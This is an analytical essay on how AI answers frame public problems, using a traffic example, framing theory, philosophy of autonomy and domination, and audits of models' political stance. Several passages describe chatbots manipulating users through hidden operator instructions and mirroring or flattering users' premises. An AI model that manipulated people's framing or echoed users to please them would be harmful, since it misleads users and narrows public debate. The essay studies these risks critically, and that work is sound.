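# Whether societies can keep control of their own development when AI systems teach people how to see problems

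## How an AI answer comes to define a problem

Large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. People use them to look things up and draft letters, and also to ask broader questions, such as why rents keep rising, what has gone wrong in the schools or what a town could do about its traffic. To answer a question like that, a system has to settle on what the problem is, what causes it and which remedies are worth mentioning.

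A society whose members learn from AI systems how to see their problems might lose control of its values and direction, even if every answer were accurate and nobody intended the loss. The argument is that answers present problems in particular ways, and people adopt those ways as their own. If enough people adopt the same ones, public debate narrows. Laws, budgets and later AI systems then build on the narrower debate, which makes the change hard to reverse. Any of these steps might not happen, and the later ones all depend on the first, which concerns what a single answer contains before it has influenced anyone.

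### Frames

Researchers who study political communication call a way of presenting an issue a *frame*. Most of them start from the political scientist Robert Entman's definition in *Framing* (1993), which describes framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. A frame can define a problem, point to a cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though a text need not do all four. In Entman's example, the Cold War frame in American news presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy.

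Traffic is a simpler example. A resident of a congested city asks an AI system what is wrong and what would help. The system could easily give at least three answers.

| | Too few roads | Too many cars | Homes too far from jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The roads cannot carry the traffic people need | More people drive than the streets can hold | People have to travel too far to reach work |
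| Cause | Road building has lagged behind growth | Driving at busy hours costs the driver little, and the buses are poor | Planning rules keep housing away from workplaces |
| Moral judgment | The city has let its drivers down | Each driver imposes delay on everyone else | The city has pushed its workers to the edge |
| Remedy | Build and widen roads | Charge for driving at busy hours, run more buses | Allow more homes near jobs |

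Anyone who accepts the top of a column will find the bottom nearly obvious. Someone who blames traffic on too few roads may have no objection to new housing, but it won't occur to them as an answer to traffic.

All three columns can be based on true statements. The city may have built few roads, charged nothing for driving at rush hour and zoned its offices miles from its flats, so a fact-checker could approve an answer drawn from any one column. An answer that includes all three can still favour one by putting it first or ending with its remedy.

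All the columns treat lost travel time as the problem with traffic. A parent might instead see the problem as danger to children crossing the road, and a neighbour might see it as fumes. Entman found this pattern in American news before the 1991 Gulf War. The coverage included a real debate over whether to go to war soon or try sanctions for longer, but it did not present negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. An answer about traffic could likewise give a balanced account of ways to reduce travel time while leaving out safety and pollution.

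As evidence that such choices matter, Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that 200 people would live under the safe programme, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but 22 percent did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. That 50-point difference should not be applied to the congestion frames, which differ in content as well as wording. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody, since readers bring their own ideas to it. Experiments on users are needed to find out whether people adopt the frames that AI systems offer.

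### What separates framing from its neighbours

Information comes closest to framing. "Traffic on the ring road peaks at eight in the morning" informs but frames very little, since a road builder, a bus planner and a housing reformer could all use it. If an answer about what is wrong with the city's traffic opens with "the ring road has had two lanes since 1975", it has begun to frame the problem, because that fact, which may be just as true, appears where a cause would. Journalists have long had this difficulty. Entman observed that reporters can follow the rules of objectivity, and even include scattered opposing facts, yet still convey one dominant frame that keeps most of the audience from making a balanced assessment.

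Agenda-setting affects which issues people regard as important. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) contrasts it with framing, which affects how people understand an issue once it has their attention. If a resident asks for the city's five most pressing problems, an answer that lists congestion first and leaves out school places can affect the agenda. If the resident asks about congestion and the answer treats it as a shortage of roads, that is framing. Agenda-setting may well be the weaker effect in AI answers, because users usually choose the topic themselves, whereas a newspaper editor chooses it for the reader. The exception is open questions such as "what should the council work on?"

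Framing is harder to separate from persuasion. In *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997) distinguished it from persuasion in the traditional sense, a change in what people believe. Suppose a resident already believes that the roads are narrow, that driving is cheap and that the flats are far from the offices. An answer that convinces her that new lanes fill up within a few years has changed a belief, while one that gets her to treat the distance between home and work as what matters most, without changing any of her beliefs, has framed the issue. Scheufele and Tewksbury describe the mechanism as a link between two ideas. For example, a news story can lead its audience to judge tax policy by its effect on unemployment without teaching them anything new about either.

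They also warned that presenting an issue as a financial risk in one text and as a social consequence in another changes the content, and that if researchers call every such difference framing, the term covers most of persuasion. By that strict standard, the three columns in the traffic example are not pure framing. Entman's wider definition suits AI answers better, because answering a real question nearly always involves choosing content and presentation together. But under the wider definition, an experiment that finds an effect of an AI system's "frame" may partly be measuring the effect of new arguments.

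Manipulation raises a moral question that the other distinctions do not. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when they hear about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses this case to ask whether a surgeon who exploits the difference is manipulating the patient. One defence is that the surgeon has to phrase the number somehow. The entry responds that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, the fact that everyone must frame information somehow does not justify choosing a frame in order to steer people.

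Two chatbots could give identical answers that treat congestion as a shortage of roads, but for different reasons. Suppose a planning department wants a bypass approved and has secretly set up the first chatbot to talk only about road capacity. That is manipulation on almost any account. Nobody chose the second chatbot's frame, which the model reproduced because it was common in its training text. Philosophers who define manipulation by a concealed intention would not count this as manipulation. Those who define it as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are unaware of and could not easily become aware of, have more reason to. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a case in between, in which a speaker sincerely and reasonably believes a conclusion but deliberately leaves out a true fact that the listener might take as evidence against it, for fear that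 the fact would mislead. An adviser who is convinced that congestion is a housing problem and keeps quiet about a good road-widening project would fit this description. The societal concern is mostly about frames that nobody chose, so showing that nobody meant any harm doesn't answer it.

### Where the frame in an answer comes from

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of writing to predict how text continues. If that writing mentions congestion mostly alongside lanes, bottlenecks and capacity, the model will probably continue a passage about congestion by discussing capacity. Entman suggested that a culture might be defined as the set of frames common in a group's talk and thought. Training text is a lopsided record of those frames because it overrepresents people who write a lot.

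In the next stage, post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, typically by showing it examples of good answers, having people or other models rate its attempts, and adjusting it towards what scores well. The model will therefore pick up the raters' preferences, whether for even-handed lists of factors or for answers that agree with the rater.

The developer, or the operator (a company or public body that builds a service on the model), can also place standing instructions ahead of every conversation, usually where the user does not see them. A carmaker's assistant and a housing agency's assistant could start from different problems even if they run on the same model. Developers and governments have written rules about some of this.

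Many systems also search the web or a private collection of documents before they answer. They add the retrieved pages to the text the model works from, and the model draws on them in its answer. If a search returns three reports by road engineers, it supplies the engineers' way of framing the problem along with the facts.

Last comes the user's own wording. "Why won't the city build enough roads?" already contains a problem, a cause and somebody to blame.

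An outsider reading a finished answer cannot tell which of these sources shaped it. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) audited six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, they note that a political pattern in the output may reflect training data, post-training, system instructions or safety policies, and is not direct evidence of an ideology in the model. Separating these causes would require access to the same model at successive stages of its training, which few outsiders have. But anyone can test the effect of the user's wording by changing it and comparing the answers.

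### How far models follow the user's terms and premises

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and three were closed.

The researchers wrote questions for opposing sides of each issue. In some pairs, only the loaded terms differ. For example, one question is whether the UK should give military assistance to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion, and the other version replaces these terms with "the Kiev regime" and Russia's "special military operation". Other questions have a built-in claim, such as that immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration depresses wages. Another test kept the question the same but added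 a short biography of the user before it. The models answered on a five-point scale. In the tests of loaded terms and built-in claims, they also wrote short free texts, which three language models scored for political stance. The scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of 200 texts.

Every model's answers moved towards the side that the wording suggested. The gap between opposing versions averaged 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 points for premises across the ten models and both kinds of answer. Changing the terms alone flipped which side the answer supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the closed ones. The closed models varied widely in the multiple-choice format, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna flipped in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flipped in less than one percent. The free-text flip rate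 is also uncertain, since for the open-weight models it ranges from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which language model scores the answers.

Biographies changed the answers when they stated a political identity. The gap between answers to a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education made little difference.

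A model that explains how immigration depresses wages when asked has done what the user wanted. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that the shift may reflect engagement with the premise as well as a change of political position. For framing, that engagement matters most. If a user asks why the city won't build enough roads and the model helpfully explains the city's reasons, the answer keeps the user's framing of the problem as a lack of roads and doesn't mention any others.

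These findings also complicate the concern about society. A model that mirrors its users doesn't impose a frame on them. It may leave each camp more settled in its own view, which is a different problem from everyone coming to share one. But the mirroring was only partial, and it was uneven. Compared with neutral survey questions, wording from the side the researchers labelled "pro" moved answers by 0.74 points, while wording from the opposite side moved them by 0.23. (Liberal biographies also pushed answers towards the "pro" side.) Something in the models besides the user's words also affected the answers. The experiment covered only single exchanges in English, so it can't show whether mirroring grows or fades over a long conversation.

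### What models supply when the user asks for help with writing

Bruinsma and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by asking models to write in Swedish. They took 97 policy propositions from three popular online voting guides, which match voters to parties, and added ten of their own. They paired each proposition with each of 77 writing tasks adapted from real user requests, such as a policy brief, a speech or a social media caption. Each pairing had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, which made 24,717 prompts per model. Between 30 July and 12 August 2026 they gave the prompts to six models and collected 148,302 responses. Another language model then classified the usable responses by stance, from wholly supportive to wholly opposed, with a separate category for refusals. Human coders had not finished checking these classifications when the study came out.

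On neutral prompts, OpenAI's model gave mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 propositions. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave mostly one-sided support on 50, and DeepSeek's model did so on 38. No model gave mostly opposing text on any proposition. The researchers caution that the wording and choice of propositions may explain the pattern. Their example of a neutral prompt already favors one side, since it asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

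Differences between models on the same prompt are harder to dismiss. On a scale from −2 to +2, Grok's texts averaged +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models together averaged almost zero. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46 and the others +0.83. A Swede who wanted help with a text on either subject would have got a different starting point depending on which app they used. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral closely resembled one another across the whole list. The Social Democrats were the nearest party to all six models, but the margins were not statistically significant.

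When the prompt named a direction, the models mostly followed it rather than their defaults. Asked to write about why a proposition was a good idea, they argued for it in 83 to 93 percent of cases on average. When asked why it was a bad idea, they argued against it in 97 to 99 percent. This fits the mimicry experiment and suggests that a model's own leaning has the most influence on people who don't already have one.

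Both studies scored stance rather than frames in Entman's full sense, and two texts with the same stance can define the problem differently. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a case for harsher sentences may dwell on victims, public order, state authority or inequality. Most of their propositions are also remedies, such as raising the tax on petrol or allowing rental housing in areas of detached homes, so somebody has decided what the problem is before a user asks for an essay. The audit therefore shows that models favour some stances when they help people write, but it cannot show which issues or causes they would raise if a user asked only what was wrong.

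### How many people ask

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). That is roughly one adult in five. McQue's report, published the day before the US midterm elections, described chatbots that got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

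Politics is a small part of what people bring to these systems. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 percent. The definition was broad, covering complaints to public agencies as well as questions about elections. The conversations came from people who had agreed to release them, had used a site for comparing models or had shared a link, so the percentage is not an estimate for all users. Even a small share would be a large number of messages, since OpenAI counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, and 1 percent of that is 180 million.

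Most of the political requests Zu found were practical. People wanted information, a draft or help with a document far more often than they stated an opinion. When someone asks for an explanation of a ballot measure without giving a view of it, the model has little to mirror, so more of the framing has to come from its training, its instructions and any search results.

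## What it would mean for a society to control its own development

Two philosophers offer usable accounts of what it means for a society to control its own development. Cornelius Castoriadis asked whether a society knows that it created its own institutions. Philip Pettit asks whether anyone holds power over people that those people have no way to check. Both accounts are more usable than defining control as freedom from influence. By that definition, no society would have any control to lose, since everyone learns from others what counts as a problem.

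### Castoriadis on societies that make themselves

The Greek-born philosopher Castoriadis argued in *The Imaginary Institution of Society* (1975) that every society creates its own institutions, including money, the family and shared ideas of a good life as well as parliaments and courts. Societies differ in whether they admit this. He called a society heteronomous if it attributes its institutions to a source outside itself, such as God, the ancestors, nature or the laws of history. Its members may break a rule or complain that an official applies it badly, but they cannot ask whether the rule is right, because they believe no human made it.

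An autonomous society knows that it made its own laws, so it can ask whether they are good. Ancient Athens was one of Castoriadis's main examples. Athenian decrees opened by stating that the measure had seemed good to the council and the people, a judgment they could later change.

AI answers could push a society towards heteronomy even if they contained no false statements. Residents of the congested city might come to treat "the roads cannot carry the traffic" as a plain description of the world, and no longer see that a person or process had put drivers' time ahead of children's safety or the cost of housing. Castoriadis died in 1997 and never considered language models, but his distinction between autonomy and heteronomy still applies, because it depends less on where a frame came from than on whether people can still recognise it as one option.

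In a 1990 interview that Cavalli recounts in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Castoriadis dismissed the idea of a person wholly outside external influence as "a philosophical fantasy" and called autonomy an ongoing process. Cavalli, who studies technology and culture at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends heavily on a person's surroundings. On this view, people can consult a chatbot without losing autonomy, as long as their surroundings still offer them something to compare its answers with.

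Castoriadis's contrast has a drawback as a standard for real societies. A religious community might believe its law comes from God, but argue every year about how to live by it and change course when things go badly. He would have called it heteronomous, yet it may have more control over its direction than a secular city that never reviews anything. Collective autonomy requires two separate abilities, recognising institutions as one's own work and being able to change them.

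### Pettit on power that nobody has to use

Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. The classic example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but he could tomorrow, so the slave is not free.

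*Digital Domination* (2025) applies this standard to AI and concludes that users need ways to hold the more powerful parties accountable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler, one far more capable than any human, would dominate its citizens unless they had an effective way to contest its decisions. A chatbot that explains traffic has far less power than a ruler, but by the same reasoning, the accuracy of its answers doesn't make people free in relation to whoever controls those answers.

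Several writers have extended the idea to knowledge. *Epistemic Domination* (Harris, 2023) defines its subject as one party's capacity to control the evidence available to another, where the other has no comparable capacity in return. Parents typically have this capacity over young children. Partners who depend on each other for information don't dominate each other in this way, because each can influence what the other knows. The capacity comes in degrees. A child's teacher reduces the parents' control by adding a source that they don't fully command. The capacity can also go unused or benefit the weaker party.

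The relationship between an AI developer and a user fits this definition fairly well. The developer can change what millions of people read about traffic, while one user has almost no influence over what the developer knows. But most adults can also read a newspaper, ask a neighbour or open a different app, so the domination is far from complete.

In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) discuss people's dependence on AI for knowledge in mathematics, where machines now produce major proofs. They describe epistemic self-governance as a community's ability to take part in choosing its questions, its standards for judging claims, its interpretations and its commitments. They consider independence incoherent, since knowledge always depends on trust in other people, texts and instruments, but a community can still govern its dependencies. For example,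 a city that takes traffic advice from an AI system would govern that dependency if it set the questions itself, checked the answers against other sources and could stop using the system.

It is less clear whether supplying a frame counts as interference. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses a model that refuses a request about the gendered wording of an email because of the values its developer built into it. The paper treats this as possible coercion through the machine, and compares it to an abusive partner limiting what someone can do with their bank account. A frame restricts people less than a refusal does. A resident who has read an answer about road capacity can still ask about housing if she thinks of it.

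Domination also requires a person or group that dominates. When a frame comes from patterns in training text, nobody chose it, though the developer may have the power to change it. Pettit's standard therefore covers the possibility that a few companies could steer public debate at will, while Castoriadis's covers a public whose views shift without anyone directing them and that stops noticing it has alternatives.

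### A test with four parts

Deliberative control is a society's ability to notice, contest and revise its goals through public reasoning, and to have those revisions take effect. It is narrower than collective autonomy and easier to check. Suppose residents, reporters and planners in the congested city have been asking AI systems about traffic for several years, and most of them now see the problem as a shortage of roads. The council is about to vote on a bypass.

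Somebody first has to notice that "too few roads" is only one way of seeing the problem. One reporter who compared several systems' answers with a housing charity's study would be enough, if readers took up the point. A researcher could test whether residents had noticed by asking a sample of them to name another cause of the jams and a goal other than saving time. Noticing is harder when the systems' answers are accurate, because there are no errors to make people question how the problem is framed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts censorship and propaganda, which work through identifiable mechanisms, with the gradual erosion of shared knowledge by many AI systems, none of which does much damage alone. It mostly discusses how that erosion makes it difficult to tell truth from falsehood, but a one-sided selection of truths is presumably even harder to spot.

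People who see the problem differently then need somewhere to challenge how it has been defined. If the council's consultation form offers only a choice of three routes for the bypass, a parent worried about dangerous crossings has nowhere to raise that objection. Arguing with the chatbot is a poor substitute. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom argument requires participants who can reconsider their own commitments. The paper argues that chatbots adapt to what the user writes but don't reconsider anything in that sense. Getting a chatbot to concede a point also usually changes only one conversation, while persuading a newspaper editor may change what thousands of people read.

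Revision means that the council can change its goal after hearing the objections, though it doesn't have to. Councillors who listen to the case for housing and still prefer the bypass have exercised control. But if their method of comparing options counts only the minutes that drivers save, they haven't exercised control, because a safer crossing scores zero whatever anyone says at the hearing.

Suppose the council decides that the real problem is the distance between homes and jobs. That decision must then take effect, which means changing planning rules, budgets and the instructions of any AI system that helps the planning department sort proposals. Otherwise, officials may go on approving road schemes. Whether a decision takes effect is the easiest part of control to check, by comparing what the council resolved with what the city spent and built over the following years.

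Failing at any one of these four is enough to break the process, though cities will fail to different degrees. Few places would do well on all four even without AI.

### The argument in premises

The argument behind the concern has six premises. If all of them hold, a society loses deliberative control and may not realise it.

1. AI answers carry frames. Evidence that systems give rival frames equal room, or only return the user's own, would refute this. The audits of writing help and loaded questions make a complete refutation unlikely, though they measured stance more than frames.
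2. People adopt those frames and go on using them as their own. An experiment would count against this if people who received different frames from an AI system described the problem in the same way a few weeks later.
3. Adoption narrows the range of frames across society. The premise would fail if heavy users of AI held as wide a variety of frames as everyone else, which could happen if systems mostly mirror their users.
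4. Feedback makes the narrowing hard to undo, because laws, budgets, news and later AI systems build on it. A quick return of variety after developers changed their models, or after people switched to other sources, would refute this.
5. The resulting values are not the society's own. No experiment can settle this by itself, since it depends on authenticity, the condition that people's values are their own and not implanted by a process they would reject. It would be false if people who learned exactly how AI had influenced their values accepted both the process and the result.
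6. Existing safeguards do not correct this. The main candidates are transparency, human oversight and public deliberation. A single safeguard that reliably brought missing frames back into decisions, at a cost that governments and companies would accept, would refute the premise.

Someone can find each of the six premises plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because it depends on all of them. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 percent.

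Weaker versions of the argument need fewer premises. If people's frames do not converge, a society might split into camps that each hold more tightly to their own frame, which would also damage public reasoning. The narrowing might last only a decade if it is not locked in, and lead a city to build one unnecessary bypass. The argument may not need the claim about whose values they are either, since a society that cannot revise a goal has lost control of it even if the goal was originally its own.

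By Pettit's standard, if a few developers could reshape public debate whenever they liked and nobody could stop them, they would already dominate the public, even if they never used that power. An experiment could weaken this argument by showing that people seldom adopt frames, because the developers would then have less power than the argument assumes, but not by showing that developers behave well.

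### Whether anyone was ever steering

A sceptic may reply that societies have no such control to lose, because technology and culture have always developed together without anyone directing them. The French philosopher Alain observed that Breton fishermen copied their boats from other boats. Bad boats sank and nobody copied them, so the fleet's design depended on which boats survived at sea. Software develops in much the same way. Engineers try variations, users take up some of them, and the products change the users, who then want different products. It is also unclear who could direct this process. Humanity cannot jointly control anything, and control by a few engineers, investors or politicians would be worrying for other reasons.

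Much of this is right, and the concern can't depend on a past in which citizens deliberately chose their way of life. Nobody voted for cities built around the car. But deliberative control requires that people can correct what they have drifted into, not that anyone is steering, and people do sometimes make such corrections. Stockholm tried a congestion charge for seven months in 2006. City residents then voted by a narrow majority to keep it, and the national government made it permanent in 2007. The charge treats congestion as a problem of too many cars, whereas cities had spent most of the previous century mainly building roads for them. Voters in surrounding municipalities that held their own referendums opposed the charge overall, so it also matters whose control is meant.

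The sceptic's view supports part of the concern, because if nobody's intentions determine how things turn out, decent developers who each make sensible decisions cannot guarantee a good outcome. The objection does lower the baseline, since the control a society has when it uses AI answers should be compared with the patchy, belated control it had before. The possible loss is therefore smaller than talk of self-government suggests. It could still be serious, because most of that earlier control consisted of correcting mistakes afterwards.

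### Schools, churches, newspapers and television

Older institutions have also taught people what to regard as a problem. Medieval churches taught that lending at interest was a sin, and later economists taught that a shortage of credit was holding back trade. Harris's examples of epistemic domination include parents who send a child to particular schools and churches, and governments that block everything except state media. American newspapers were leaving options out of their coverage long before chatbots existed. One AI specialist surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argued that people already absorb misinformation from sources such as television news, which limits the additional harm AI can do. The comment was about false information, but a similar limit could apply to AI's influence on how people frame problems.

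Writers who consider AI different from earlier technologies usually point to the small number of suppliers, the privacy of the conversation, adaptation to the user and speed. Zalmanson (2025), a professor at Tel Aviv University who studies algorithmic culture, described AI's influence as "more intimate and pervasive" than that of any earlier technology. This claim comes from a short essay about the coming decade and is not based on measurements. Some of the features it combines are also much newer than others.

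The small number of suppliers is the weakest difference between AI and earlier influences on how people see problems. Britain had one television broadcaster until 1955, and three networks dominated American television news for decades. A national school curriculum also sets a single default for millions of children. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, claim that generative AI is the first technology to make the majority's way of knowing the infrastructure of knowledge itself and to treat every other way as a deviation. The curriculum example suggests that the difference is one of degree. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It warns that AI agents could foster "monocultures" in how people frame problems, and notes that search engines can also marginalize unusual knowledge.

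The breadth of a single supplier does look new. One system answers questions about traffic, illness, marriage and tax that people used to take to institutions with different habits of thought. Having several suppliers also helps less if they resemble one another. On Harris's account, rival sources weaken each other's hold on a person, but sources with the same information and aims do not. In the Swedish audit, four of the six models favoured very similar positions.

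Privacy is a stronger difference, at least from the mass media. Everyone could watch the same news bulletin, and a rival could quote and attack it the next morning. Parents can open a school textbook. But normally only the user sees a chatbot's answer, so a shared frame is harder to notice. Thousands of residents could receive it without any of them knowing that the others had. Conversations with priests, doctors and teachers were private too, but no researcher could put the same question to every priest in a country. Researchers can put thousands of questions to a model in a few days, which partly makes up for the privacy of individual conversations.

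Chatbots adapt to each user, unlike newspapers and television. Good teachers do this too, but not on this scale. This both supports and weakens the argument, since a system that mirrors its users may persuade them better than a broadcast but is less likely to make them all think alike. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists both dangers: similarly tuned models could narrow public ideas, and flattering private conversations could harden individual views. Both could happen at once. People might agree on what the problem is, without having discussed it, while disagreeing more firmly about remedies.

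What AI systems teach can change much faster than what schools teach. A new curriculum takes years to write and longer to reach every classroom, and teachers resist or reinterpret it on the way. A developer can replace a model, and with it the default answer to millions of questions, in a day. The developer could fix a narrow answer just as quickly, if someone had noticed it and the developer agreed. The speed of adoption is less unusual. Chatbots reached about half of American adults within four years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while television went from about one American household in ten in 1950 to nearly nine in ten by 1960.

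### How experts rate the risk

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The participants judged 24 risks over the next five years, rating severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise.

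None of the 24 matches the concern about frames exactly. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI decisions that diminish human control. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers misplaced trust and dependence. "Loss of consensus reality" sounds closer, but the study defines it as personalised misinformation that leaves people seeing only what fits their existing beliefs. The argument above instead concerns true content and convergence.

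Loss of consensus reality was among the three greatest concerns of 21.6 percent of the experts. The same share chose dangerous AI capabilities, and 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity, and loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks. The experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

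The severity scale is badly suited to this concern because it measures harms such as deaths, financial losses, damage to infrastructure, rights violations and voter suppression. A country that kept free elections and working courts could score as suffering negligible harm even if its whole public debate framed problems in only one way. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture security disasters on such a scale than gradual social change. Five years is also a short time for such change. The low severity ranking of overreliance is therefore weak evidence that the concern is minor.

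The 5 percent figure is also poor evidence that the risk is grave. The panel consisted of people who work on AI risk, some of whom put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

Some of the written comments address the concern more directly than the ratings do. One expert described overreliance as a gradual erosion of judgment that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and would be extremely hard to reverse once institutions had absorbed it. Another put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10 percent, or 5 percent with precautions, citing value lock-in and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles. A third expected the risk to be neglected over the next five years, even though those years might offer the only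 chance to prevent the worst cases. The researchers selected these comments partly for being representative, but did not report how many experts shared each view.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) deals with the subject more directly. Its 30 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. It defines epistemic risks as threats to people's shared ability to form accurate beliefs, reason soundly and keep their sources of information reliable, and it identifies three main mechanisms. First, AI can persuade and manipulate people. Second, it encourages cognitive offloading, or handing one's thinking to a machine, in a way the paper describes as different in kind from the effect of earlier technologies. Third, feedback between people and AI systems, or among AI systems, can narrow the range of ideas that both people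 and AI draw on.

The feedback mechanism is closest to the argument about frames, because it can operate even when every answer is true. Offloading affects people's ability to notice alternatives, because those who leave the analysis of a problem to a machine get less practice at thinking of them. Yang and colleagues think feedback is already making ideas more alike and might later lead to fragmentation, and they expect the three mechanisms to amplify one another. They wrote as researchers urging action, so their agreement doesn't show what the field as a whole thinks. They don't regard decline as inevitable, and they think AI could improve how societies reason to an unprecedented degree, though not by default.

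## When a change of values is still a society's own

The fifth premise of the argument is that the values a society acquires through AI answers are not its own. A change of values doesn't prove this by itself, because every society's values change. Offices that had an ashtray on every desk in 1970 now ban smoking, and hardly anyone thinks their countries lost control of their development.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology, economics and sociology that people keep forming preferences throughout their lives. In large international surveys, values differ between generations. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that a society's values change as people who grew up in different conditions replace their elders. Preferences also shift with age, hunger and the wording of a question. Influence alone therefore can't disqualify a value as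 a society's own. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. It is hard to say what makes a change permissible, for a city or a country as well as for one person.

### How technology changes values

Technology has often contributed to such changes. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) builds on work by the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Sætra, who distinguish six mechanisms by which this happens.

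| Mechanism | Example | What happened to values |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions: new options | Ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had failed | Doctors and families had to decide when it was right to switch them off |
| Decisions: new costs | Effective contraception made unplanned pregnancy much less likely | Sex outside marriage lost much of its stigma in many countries |
| Relationships: new partners | Phones and the internet connected distant strangers | People had to work out what they owed to someone they would never meet |
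| Relationships: new expectations | Email on phones made staff reachable at night | A slow reply began to seem rude, and some countries gave workers a right to disconnect |
| Relationships: new balance of power | Online prices let American car buyers compare dealers | Salespeople began to bargain more honestly |
| Perception | Ultrasound showed expectant parents a picture of the fetus | Many came to see it as a patient, or as a child already |

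AI advice could work through several of these at once. A chatbot makes a second opinion on a planning application almost free, and by helping a resident write a competent objection, it gives them a little more power against the planning department. But frames work mainly by changing how people perceive a problem.

Before ultrasound, parents knew a fetus mainly through the mother feeling it move. The scan showed it as a separate figure on a screen. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argued that this made the fetus a possible patient, whose measurements could be normal or worrying, and gave parents a decision to make. The effect depended on what people already believed. Those who thought of the fetus as a child took the picture as confirmation, while others saw a medical condition they could act on.

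People also see things differently when they borrow a model from their tools. In the age of clockwork, physicists described the universe as a mechanism, and psychologists with computers later described the mind as a computer. Traffic engineers often compare a road to a pipe, which makes a child who crosses slowly an obstruction to the flow. Somebody who thinks of the same street as a place where people live may see the cars as the obstruction, though the engineer could agree with them about the number of cars, their speed and the width of the road. If an AI system explained traffic jams to thousands of residents by comparing roads to pipes, they would notice different things on the way to work, even if all their factual beliefs were accurate.

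Hopster and colleagues reply that the six mechanisms leave out a step they call conceptual mediation. A technology creates a new situation, but people need concepts to decide what it means morally. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had irreversibly failed. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published an influential report on the condition, and the concept of brain death took hold. Doctors could use it to justify switching off the ventilator and taking organs from a body whose heart was still beating, because the donor already counted as dead. Having ventilators did not settle either question. Japan had the same machines, but its parliament did not allow surgeons to take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997, and then only if the donor had agreed in writing.

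Reproductive autonomy is another example. In vitro fertilisation, which first led to a birth in 1978, gave infertile couples, same-sex couples and single people new ways to have children. Advocates described these options as a matter of reproductive autonomy, which made access a question of rights. Several countries now protect such a right in law. Old concepts can also slow change. People who believe that only humans can have moral rights will not extend them to robots, however capable the robots become.

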